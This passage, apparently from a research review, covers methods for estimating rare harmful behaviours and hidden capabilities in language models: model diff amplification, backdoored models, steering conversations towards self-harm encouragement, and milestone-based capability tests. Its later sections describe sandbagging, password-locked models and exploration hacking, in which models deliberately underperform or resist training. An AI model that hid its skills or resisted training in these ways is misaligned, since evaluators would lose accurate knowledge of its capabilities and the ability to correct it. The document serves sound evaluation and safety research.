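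Most of this gain may come from asking for a list. People rated the variety of the jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the two kinds of list on simple questions with many valid answers. In lists of up to 100, GPT-4o gave 93% of the valid answers when asked for a plain list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model gave 92% with plain lists and 94% with probabilities.

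The method needs a capable model. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave every answer a probability of zero in 46 of 100 tests and listed only invalid answers in another 14.

### What the stated probabilities measure

If the stated probabilities matched the base model's, a tester could recover the original distribution without access to the base model. The best evidence that they match comes from asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. Averaged over ten trials, its stated probabilities were close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. In response to single requests, the model kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas.

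However, RedPajama's frequencies are only a proxy for the base model's. A model that has learned roughly how prominent each state is could produce similar numbers without reproducing its base distribution. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues checked the stated probabilities only on closed sets, such as states, countries and programming languages. No comparable reference exists for jokes.

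Counting the listed answers instead of using their stated probabilities also distorts the estimates. If a list of 20 contains no repeats, each answer makes up 5% of the total, even one that the base model gives 20% of the time.

The stated probabilities can also be far from the target's own behaviour. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the probabilities that Llama-3.3-70B stated for flight destinations with the choices it made when asked repeatedly for one destination. At a temperature of 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions was 0.61, where 0 means they are identical and the divergence cannot exceed 1.

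The probabilities a model states often predict people's behaviour better than its sampled answers do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that asking models for the whole distribution of survey answers more than halved the gap between their results and the human results. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models matched human behaviour better when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled from them.

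A tester who wants the probability of an output under the target or the base model should therefore calculate it from that model's logits, using the original prompt. Comparing the two probabilities shows how far fine-tuning suppressed a short answer such as "Wyoming". For a joke, the calculation gives the probability of only one exact wording.

### Sampling from the base model or at a higher temperature

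When the base model is available, sampling from it directly shows how often it gives each answer, but the samples also include its mistakes. On grade-school maths, Olmo 3's base model was right in 56% of attempts, compared with 93% for the version trained to reason. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) proposes using a base model and an aligned model together to generate each response, combining the base model's variety with the aligned model's quality.

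In theory, applying a temperature of $\gamma$ to the probabilities of whole responses would reverse the preference for typical text and restore the base model's proportions among equally good answers. Ordinary decoding temperature doesn't have this effect because it acts on single tokens. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that narrowing persisted at high temperatures, and that the markers a chat system places around each message contributed to it. West and Potts found that adjusting the temperature did not remove the bias in random numbers either.

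Temperature can still help in combination with other methods. Zhang and colleagues varied temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on two models, and verbalized sampling consistently gave a better balance of variety and quality than single requests or plain lists. At high temperatures, a tester also needs to filter out incoherent text. Filtering by the target's average token probability takes little compute, but a threshold that is too strict will also remove minority answers.

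### Exaggerating what training changed

Fine-tuning can also add unwanted behaviour by accident. *Model diff amplification* searches for it by exaggerating the difference between a model before and after training. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced the method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. At each step, the next token comes from the logits

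$$v_{\text{amplified}} = v_{\text{after}} + a\,(v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}})$$

where $a$ is positive. With $a$ at 1, a token that training made ten times as likely relative to the alternatives becomes ten times as likely again. Logit-path extrapolation samples between a less safe variant and the target, whereas amplification continues past the target, away from the earlier model. It therefore brings out what training added. To find behaviour that training suppressed, a tester would have to move back towards the earlier model.

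Aranguri and McGrath tested three small or medium-sized models. The first had been trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and they measured harmful replies to an unrelated personal question. The second was partway through reinforcement learning, and they measured compliance with one harmful request. The third had a backdoor, which its developers had created by training it to produce a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared. Aranguri and McGrath sampled this model without the trigger.

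| Model | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 5% bad advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| After 5% of reinforcement learning | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| With a backdoor | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

For the first model, about 30,000 ordinary rollouts or 90 amplified ones give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. In the second case, the amplified samples gave an early warning, and by the end of training the ordinary model complied once in 100 rollouts.

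Replies that the judge marks as harmful still need checking. Six randomly chosen from those it marked in the first test include one that merely suggests building a friendship with a husband before leaving him. Aranguri and McGrath describe the replies as coherent but don't report their probabilities under the ordinary model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* develops a similar method of amplifying logit differences for audits.

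### Keeping responses that differ from one another

Amplification requires an earlier version of the model. The method in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) needs only the target model, though it uses that model's internal states. For a fixed prompt, it generates many short response openings, keeps a smaller set that is both coherent and varied, then extends those openings and prunes again. It measures coherence by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. No judge guides the pruning, so the search isn't limited to failures that a judge already recognises, though a judge still has to classify the final responses.

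The tests covered four open models and four sets of 100 harmful requests. A final set of 16 responses contained at least one unsafe answer for 83% of requests on average, compared with 45% for 16 plain samples. With 64 responses, the figures were 96% and 70%.

These comparisons leave out the tokens used to generate the discarded openings. The 16-response version generates up to 94,000 tokens per request, as many as 184 full-length plain responses. Plain sampling succeeded on 70% of requests with 64 responses and about 97% with 1,024, so 184 might roughly match the method's 83%. If so, the 16-response version mainly saves reading, because a person checks 16 responses instead of 184. The 64-response version more clearly saves computation, since it nearly matches 1,024 plain samples with about a fifth of the tokens.

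The target samples every token at its normal temperature, so every response found is one the target could write unaided. But the pruning favours unusual responses and, unlike weighted ensemble sampling, doesn't track how much probability each remaining response represents. The share of unsafe responses in the final set therefore can't be converted into the rate at which the target normally produces them.

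### Steering a conversation towards a described behaviour

Some behaviours appear only in the course of a conversation. BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool, starts from a short description of a behaviour. An auditor model invents scenarios in which it might occur, talks to the target as a user would, and scores each conversation from 0 to 10. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, add two kinds of search. The auditor revises its approach after seeing earlier scores, and the target's replies come from a tilted distribution:

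$$Q(\text{token}) \propto P(\text{token})\,P(\text{token}\mid\text{instruction})^{b}$$

The second factor is the target's probability for the token when instructed to show the behaviour, and $b$ sets the strength of the tilt. A token needs a reasonable probability both with and without the instruction to have a good chance of being selected. A floor also excludes tokens that are too unlikely without the instruction.

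They tested four models with 3 to 4.5 billion parameters on eight behaviours, using 100 scenarios for each. With the same computing budget, their method scored higher than BLOOM with repeated sampling in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. This means that the judge gave full marks to the selected conversation in every scenario, not that the target always behaves this way.

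Skapars and Manino also checked how probable the steered replies were under the unmodified target. In the self-harm test, the geometric mean of their token probabilities was 40%, compared with 27.5% for the ordinary replies. This rules out gibberish but doesn't show that the steered replies are common. Multiplying two similar distributions favours the most likely wording, much as lowering the temperature does, which raises the average even if the content is rare. The lowest token probability was about 1%, far higher than in the ordinary replies, but five tokens at that level would still reduce a reply's probability by a factor of 10 billion.

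One of the eight behaviours, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation, was a harmless control based on a quirk that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Gemma-4-E4B seemed the safest model on several harmful behaviours, but the gap between it and the other models was largest on goblins. Skapars and Manino therefore suggest that it may be harder to steer, which a tester without the control could mistake for safety.

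### What the examples are good for

Developers can diagnose a failure by reading examples of it for a common cause and looking for the training stage or data responsible. They can also train on the examples. Further safety training on Hajra and colleagues' unsafe responses reduced the success rate of later attacks to 24%, compared with 36% after training on unsafe responses from plain sampling. Varied harmless examples are also useful for training. Small models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on synthetic maths questions averaged 36.1% accuracy on three benchmarks when the questions came from verbalized sampling, and 30.6% when they came from single requests.

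A third use is testing a monitor, the system that watches for the behaviour after deployment. Running it on the collected examples shows which ones it misses. It may catch a different share of real failures, though, if steering has produced mostly blatant cases or only one form of the behaviour.

No fixed factor converts the hit rate under steering into a deployment rate. Goodfire presents amplification as a tool for detecting behaviour, not for measuring its prevalence. In its medical-advice tests, amplification made harmful replies between 10 and 300 times as common. If an amplified model misbehaves once in 30 rollouts, those factors would put its ordinary rate between 1 in 300 and 1 in 9,000, and a different model could fall outside that range. Estimating the deployment rate would require reweighting the samples or doing a separate run of sampling without steering.

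Skapars and Manino measured the mismatch by counting how many ordinary replies it took to match the score of one steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898. For Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the scores for political bias and encouragement of self-harm by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but matching the steered score took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

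## Looking for latent dangerous capabilities

Flattery or a political slant can appear in a single sentence. A dangerous capability usually takes a long sequence of correct steps, any of which can go wrong, and the model must also be willing to start. For a fixed prompt, the probability of success is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

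Refusal training mainly lowers how often a model attempts a task. Suppose a base model attempts a task in 80% of rollouts and succeeds in half of its attempts. If refusal training cuts attempts to 1 in 1,000 rollouts and leaves the skill intact, the success rate per rollout falls from 40% to 1 in 2,000. A much less skilled model that always tries but succeeds only once in 2,000 attempts has the same success rate. But if someone retrains both models to stop refusing, the skilled one will succeed half the time, while the other will still succeed once in 2,000 attempts.

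A judge that records attempts as well as successes can distinguish the two models. In 10,000 rollouts, both would succeed 5 times, but the skilled model would make about 10 attempts and the other would make 10,000. The few attempts that get past refusal training may not be typical, though, because a model may refuse less often on easier versions of a task. Steering can produce more attempts but may damage the skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists finding efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities among the open research problems.

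### Ten steps at 10% each

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The chance of completing all ten in one run is $0.1^{10}$, so plain sampling would need about 10 billion runs for one success. If a tester can save the state after each correct step and restart from there, each step takes about ten attempts and the whole task takes about 100.

Those 100 attempts produce one complete success but a poor estimate of its probability. With ten attempts at every step, there is a 99% chance that at least one step produces no successes, which would make the estimate zero. With 1,000 attempts per step, or 10,000 in total, the relative standard error is about 30%.

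This is splitting with levels chosen by hand. The product of the success rates is correct if the tester measures each rate from the states that the model itself reaches, in the proportions in which it reaches them. A tester who uses prepared states instead is assuming that the chance of passing a step doesn't depend on how the run got there.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example, easily extended to ten, of how multiplying the steps' success rates can misestimate the success rate of the whole task. Suppose a hidden factor, such as whether the model has understood the task, determines whether every step succeeds, and is favourable in one fresh run out of ten. Each step tested alone then succeeds 10% of the time, but so does the whole ten-step task, so the product of the step rates is a billion times too low. The product can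 also be too high, if the model tends to pass early steps in a clumsy way that spoils later ones.

### Testing milestone and expert estimates

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this idea to dangerous-capability testing in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their *milestone method* divides a task into ordered subtasks, starts an agent (a model with tools) at each subtask as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates.

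For milestones that the agent never passed, they used *expert best-of-N*. The model proposes $N$ possible next actions, and an expert reads them from most to least probable and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the $i$-th action, the step contributes a factor of $1/(i(i+1))$, and the estimate is the product of these factors.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both methods on ten harmless tasks in logic, maths and programming. They compared the milestone estimates, based on 100 attempts per milestone, with 100 complete runs. When a run counted only if it passed every milestone in order, the estimates matched the results on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the true rate was above the estimate's 97.5% limit on seven tasks, because the agents also succeeded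 in ways not covered by the milestones.

On nine tasks, the true success rate was at most about twice the milestone estimate. On the hardest task, the estimate was about 0.1%, but the agent gave the right final answer in 3 of 100 runs. Three successes are too few to measure the error precisely, but the error was largest where success was rarest, and testers most need the method when success is rare.

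The starting states also affected the estimate on that task. Few runs passed the first milestone, and their work was a poor basis for the second. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, although only 1 complete run in 100 passed both milestones in order.

Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the true rates. On the easiest task, which the agent completed in 96% of runs, the estimate was 0.4%. The factor for a step is at most one half, even if almost any action would work, so ten easy steps reduce the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. The formula works better on hard steps. If one action in ten would help and the list is in random order, the factor averages 0.083, close to the correct value of 0.1. But long tasks usually include many easy steps.

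Højmark and colleagues recommended trying established rare-event methods, including weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues have since adapted to language models.

### When every milestone test fails

On one of Phuong and colleagues' four-milestone tasks, two models each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. The team estimated that the probability of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed these results and found that their implications for repeated attempts depend on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

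Let an attempt be one try at one milestone. If each of $k$ milestones has the same small success probability $p$, the chance of completing the task within $B$ attempts is roughly

$$Bp^k \;\text{ if a failure erases all progress,}\qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}\;\text{ if it erases none}$$

After forty failures, the upper bound on the success rate at every milestone is 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, because $0.912^{40}$ is about 0.025. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, this bound keeps the completion probability below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. The limit falls to 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

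The difference is much larger in the ten-step example. A user who can recognise a correct step and retry from there has a 55% chance of finishing within 100 attempts, compared with less than 1 in 100 million for a user who has to start again after every failure. The 1-in-10-billion figure for a single run therefore greatly understates a persistent user's chance of success.

Ruling out success in a long campaign can take millions of tests. To show that a model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones within a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

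These guarantees assume that the agent must pass every milestone to succeed, and that its chance of passing each one is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The milestone tests can't check either assumption. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, alternative routes raised the success rate on most tasks.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

When a task has no clear milestones, testers can have the model attempt the whole task hundreds or thousands of times. How much these attempts reveal about future versions depends on what further training does. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer and training reinforces the correct ones. If this training only makes existing solutions more likely, many samples from today's model can show what training could make reliable, but if it creates new abilities, the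 samples may miss them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. On another, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

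Lucky guesses explain little of this gap. The researchers took the 25 hardest problems the base model had solved in a grade-school maths set, read its successful answers, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They sampled both models at the same temperature and with a top-p cut-off, which can hide rare answers. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, increased the range of problems a model could solve.

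*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models question by question, allowing up to 16,384 tries per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the single-try success rate from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved every question within 2,048 tries.

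Other researchers have found larger gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a small model that failed all 128 tries at each problem in one family, then solved all the problems after reinforcement learning in stages.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how such jumps happen. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.24% of tries. Raising each step to 70% increases this to 17%. To test this, they trained models only on single steps of unfamiliar algebra problems, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had never solved in 128 tries, it solved 22.6% at least once in eight tries after training. Success rates on the longer problems also correlated with the product of the step success rates, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

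Wang and colleagues consider this a new capability because they define a capability by success within a limited number of tries. But a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing on all of 128 tries, and an 8% chance of failing on all of 1,024. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how rare success can be and still count as an existing ability.

Step success rates matter more to a tester than the threshold. If training raised the success rate of each step in the ten-step example from 10% to 90%, the success rate for the whole task would rise from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 3. Even a billion failed runs of the whole task would have given no warning of this, but testers could have seen it coming from a few hundred tests of the separate steps.

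Training methods have also changed since the early comparisons. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model succeeds more often, with either one try or 256, when a teacher guides it on problems at the edge of its ability. This fits the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that reinforcement learning may unlock new behaviour mainly when the model is already close to succeeding.

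Running thousands of tries at every problem takes a lot of compute, so Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict success over many tries from far fewer. They use a beta-binomial distribution, which allows the success rate to vary between problems, and give harder problems a larger share of the tries. Such predictions depend heavily on how the distribution is fitted for success rates near zero, where successes are scarcest.

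### Models that hide a skill

All these estimates assume that a model does its best whenever it attempts a task. A model might instead *sandbag*, appearing to try but deliberately giving a poor answer. A judge would record a failed attempt, so the tester would conclude that the model lacked the skill.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models with known hidden skills. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then try to recover the skill without the password and compare the result with the model's performance when given the password.

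Training on correct demonstrations worked well. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject often recovered performance in others too. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable than training on demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance on some tasks, but only if the locked model already gave enough good answers to reinforce. It did poorly when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at maths, and failed when the locked model produced random tokens. One of the main procedures drew 32,000 answers, so a skill that appeared far less often than that would probably never have been reinforced. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to miss the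 same rare successes as plain sampling, whereas a demonstration supplies a success directly.

These skills may have been unusually easy to recover because the researchers hid them by fine-tuning. When they trained very small models with the password from the start, unlocking the skills took two to four times as much data. A model that hid a skill for some other reason might also use a more complicated method than checking for a password.

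*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that hide their skills. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and another team had to find those two. The auditors classified only one model correctly using transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' internal states, and two when they could also train the models.

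The auditors did poorly even though training on one correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes also improved honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Training on demonstrations of other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, didn't reliably recover the hidden skills.

A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to know why its score was low, because the score after training is more relevant whatever the reason. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution. It remains the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

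### When a negative result is informative

When a model succeeds at a task, that proves it can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, but failures are harder to interpret.

For sampling, the number of real attempts matters more than the number of rollouts. If 4,000 of 10,000 rollouts are real attempts and none succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.075% on the success rate per attempt. If only five are real attempts, the bound is 45%. The rollouts would then still show that success is rare under the tested conditions, but they would provide almost no evidence about the model's skill.

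Even thousands of failed attempts are evidence that a model lacks a capability only if it was performing as well as it could, and that evidence applies only to the resources it had. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes how difficult a task it can complete. Evaluators should therefore report the limit with any negative result.

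If a model still fails at a task after fine-tuning on correct demonstrations of that task, the failure can be stronger evidence that it lacks the skill. The tester should also show that the same procedure recovers a comparable skill from a model known to be hiding it. Failure after reinforcement learning alone is weaker evidence, because a model may be able to resist the training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026) trained models that could do this while still performing well on related tasks.

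A model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have learned the skill from the new training, so the test needs a control model, as relearning tests on unlearned models do. One demonstration can teach very little of a complex task, but thousands might teach a lot. The retrained model's success rate also doesn't measure how the target model behaves as deployed. It is better evidence of what someone able to retrain the target could obtain.

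Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for tasks that no human expert can do, because there may be no correct demonstrations to train on. Testers would then have to use imperfect demonstrations or reinforcement learning, which recovered hidden skills less reliably in the researchers' experiments.

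## Checking an estimate when the true value is unknown

A failed capability test is more convincing when the same procedure has already recovered a skill that someone deliberately hid. A tail estimate needs similar testing, because a tester who reports a rate of 1 in 10 million usually can't draw enough plain samples to confirm it. Several checks that take little compute can expose a bad estimate. Passing them all doesn't prove that the estimate is right, because the samples may have missed some form of the behaviour.

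### When a few samples carry the estimate

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted set is worth. For hits with importance weights $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A hundred hits with equal weights have an effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, of 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 0.00001 and the other has 0.00101, $n_{\text{eff}}$ drops to 3.9. The relative standard error calculated from $n$ samples is $\sqrt{1/n_{\text{eff}} - 1/n}$. If the hundred hits came from 1,000 samples, the error is 9.5% with equal weights and 51% with the uneven ones.

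The sums used to calculate the effective sample size should include only the hits, meaning the samples that show the behaviour. If they included the misses, 1,000 samples from the target itself would have an effective sample size of 1,000 even if none of them showed the behaviour.

A tester should also calculate the largest weight's share of the total, which is 50.5% in the uneven example. If that share is $m$, the effective sample size can't exceed $1/m^2$. A person should then read the rollout with the largest weight to check the judge's decision. If the judge was wrong, correcting the error cuts the estimate in the example by about half. Otherwise, the proposal probably undersamples a form of the behaviour that the target produces more readily, and the tester needs a broader proposal.

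Both checks detect uneven weights among the hits, but they can't detect a form of the behaviour that never appears in the sample. In the earlier example of the two insults, a typical run has an effective sample size of about 500 and a largest share of 0.2%, yet its estimate is too low by a factor of 11. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that when the sample is much smaller than their KL rule requires, the estimate is usually too low, because the sample has probably missed the rollouts with the largest weights.

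Another quick check is to average the weights over all the proposal's samples, including the misses. The average should be 1, because $\sum_x Q(x)\,P(x)/Q(x) = 1$. An average far from 1 can be a sign of a programming error, such as calculating the target's probabilities at the wrong temperature. The check can't detect a missing rare event, though, because leaving out the more common insult would change the average by only 0.00001.

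### Repeating the run

Repeating a run with the same proposal measures only random error. Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method, GA-AMLS, five times on each of 264 target tokens with known probabilities. Repeated estimates for the same token typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less. The errors varied far more between tokens, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 5 to 1,300, depending on the model and prompts. Differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors, so error bars based on repeated runs would have been far too narrow.

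Changing the proposal is more informative. Every valid proposal gives the same answer on average, so a large disagreement means at least one run is unreliable. The higher estimate usually deserves more attention, once a person has ruled out false positives. Suppose two proposals give estimates of 1 in a million and 100 in a million. Dividing each by 40 gives two lower limits that hold together at least 95% of the time. The second limit is 2.5 in a million, so the first estimate is probably too low.

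The tester can also calculate how likely each proposal was to produce the other's hits, without new samples. A hit that is common under the target but very unlikely under one proposal shows a form of the behaviour that the proposal undersamples. This works only if at least one proposal finds that form, so the proposals should be of different kinds. Two models steered along the same direction will tend to miss the same forms.

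### Convergence checks for chains

Methods based on MCMC need checks for chains that get stuck. Testers usually look at how often a chain accepts a proposed change, how many steps apart two of its states must be to be roughly independent, and whether separate chains agree. If states about 10 steps apart are roughly independent, 900 steps give about as much information as 90 independent samples.

Parulekar and Liu recorded the first two measures for GA-AMLS. The acceptance rates were close to the intended 57%, and in the runs they examined, the chains took 9 to 13 of the 900 steps at each level to become roughly independent of their earlier state. Acceptance rates were just as good in runs whose estimates were more than 1,000 times too low. The chains in those runs moved freely, but the fitted distribution they sampled from gave too little probability to the activations that produce the rare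 behaviour.

In a sensitivity test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, the default distribution gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low. A version with thinner tails gave six, a normal distribution gave eleven, and a version with heavier tails gave none. A tester who didn't know the true values couldn't have counted these failures, but would have seen the estimates change enormously with an unverified assumption.

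### Planting a behaviour at a known rate

A more demanding check is to run the whole procedure on a behaviour whose rate is known. For example, a colleague could prepare a second model that always includes the same made-up word, and have it write one whole response in a million while the target model writes the rest. The word then appears in almost exactly 1 in a million responses. The probability of any response from the combined system is the weighted average of its probabilities under the two models, so importance weights can still be computed.

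This check can catch a consistent error at any stage, from a judge that misses the behaviour to a formula with a missing factor. If the colleague plants two forms of the behaviour without describing them to the person building the proposal, the check can also show whether the search tends to miss one. But a planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one, so finding both planted forms doesn't show that the search has found every form of the real behaviour.

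### Estimates far below the tested range

Researchers usually check a new method against plain sampling, which limits the check to fairly common events. Angell and colleagues could compare estimates only down to 1 in 10,000. Their estimate for Phi-4 on one request, 5 in a trillion, is 20 million times lower. At that rate, plain sampling would need about 200 billion responses to expect one hit.

If the judge classified the hits correctly, the estimate of 5 in a trillion supports a lower limit of 0.25 in a trillion, but it is poor evidence that the true rate isn't much higher than the estimate.

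High estimates are easier to check than low ones. Angell and colleagues drew 200 plain samples for reworded requests with the highest estimated risks, and the share of harmful responses agreed with the estimates. This check can catch an overestimate, but not a dangerous request that the method wrongly rated as safe.

Dorman and colleagues' estimates for children's stories went about 25 million times lower than their plain samples could reach. Eshra and colleagues are more careful about RARETRAP, their method for finding prompts that make models run on. They restrict their "quantitative claims about probability-estimation accuracy to the probability range covered by these comparisons", which were with plain sampling. They say the method can reach rarer events by using more levels, but they don't claim it would be as accurate there.

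It seems right to be cautious about estimates for events too rare to check, because errors can grow as events become rarer. Parulekar and Liu chose the settings for GA-AMLS using tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which plain sampling can measure. Some estimates for rarer tokens were still more than 1,000 times too low. Before trusting an estimate for rarer events than those tested, a tester should at least check whether the error already grows with rarity within the tested range.

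### A lower bound that holds with certainty

The lower limits above can be wrong up to 5% of the time. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower limit that can't be wrong, provided the judge is right. They treat a model's possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it. If the opening of a response already contains the behaviour, every continuation in that branch counts as an instance of it.

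Suppose the event is any response that mentions a goblin, and a search of the tree finds three openings that do.

| Opening | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblins" | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| "The goblin" | 0.09 × 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| "The old goblin" | 0.09 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.000045 |
| Total | | 0.000325 |

None of these openings is the start of another, so no response counts twice. The model therefore mentions a goblin in at least 3.25 of every 10,000 responses. This lower bound holds even if the search missed most of the tree, because anything it missed can only raise the total.

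Openings give a much better bound than complete responses, because one short opening covers all its continuations. But the method requires a judge that counts a behaviour regardless of what follows it.

Nazeri and colleagues prioritise openings that are fairly probable and whose internal states resemble those of harmful responses. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the bound will be low but still valid. The bound never falls as the search continues, so the tester can stop at any time without biasing it.

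The test used four prompts and a budget of 1,000 tokens for each setting. The table gives the results at temperature 1, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step. The upper limits are Clopper–Pearson limits calculated from plain samples, which used the same token budget and contained no hits.

| Model and prompt | Certified lower bound | Upper limit from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
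| Phi-4, first prompt | 2.3 in 100 trillion | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, second prompt | 4.3 in 10 million | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, third prompt | 7.9 in 10 billion | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fourth prompt | 1.8 in 100 million | 10.2% |

The true rate could be anywhere between the two limits, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000 even for the second prompt. These bounds prove that the behaviour is possible but give little idea how often it occurs. The comparison also favours the tree search. Judging from the upper limits, 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 to 70 plain responses. The budget leaves out the 128 example responses used to guide each search and, apparently, the computation needed to score each new branch.

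A higher certified bound doesn't mean a riskier model. For the fourth prompt, the bound was 74 times higher at a temperature of 0.4 than at 1. The true rate may have changed too, but the same gap could appear just because the search happened to find more at 0.4.

The search can still provide useful leads. In one test, it found an odd opening token that had a low probability but was consistently among the ten most likely. When a response began with this token, harmful text followed.

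### Why there is no matching upper bound

Proving an upper bound on a behaviour's probability would require a list of complete harmless responses with a total probability close to 1. To prove that the behaviour is rarer than 1 in a million, that total would have to exceed 99.9999%. This might be feasible for one-word answers. With longer answers, each complete response is so improbable that even an enormous list would have a very small total probability.

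Sampling from a proposal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 samples from a proposal and sees no hits. If the proposal makes every form of the behaviour at least 100 times as common as the target does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, 100 times lower than plain sampling would give. But the tester would have to know this about forms that nobody has seen, and the bound is invalid if the proposal neglects even one of them.

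The plain-sampling bound of about $3/n$ is therefore the one to report unless the tester can justify something stronger.

### When an underestimate costs more

Even when researchers know the true values, they have to decide which errors matter most. Squared error on a logarithmic scale and the Itakura–Saito loss are both infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu propose the *shifted-power loss*, which avoids this with a small constant $\varepsilon$ and has a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how heavily it penalises underestimates. When averaging the loss over events of different rarity, they multiply it by $p^{\,\alpha-2}$, where $p$ is the true probability, so that a given relative error receives about the same penalty at any probability.

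The choice of $\alpha$ also affects which single number to report when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a tester considers rates of 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 equally likely. The last column gives the number to report for the lowest expected loss in this case, ignoring the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$.

| $\alpha$ | Cost of an estimate 10 times too low, relative to one 10 times too high | Best single report |
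|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |

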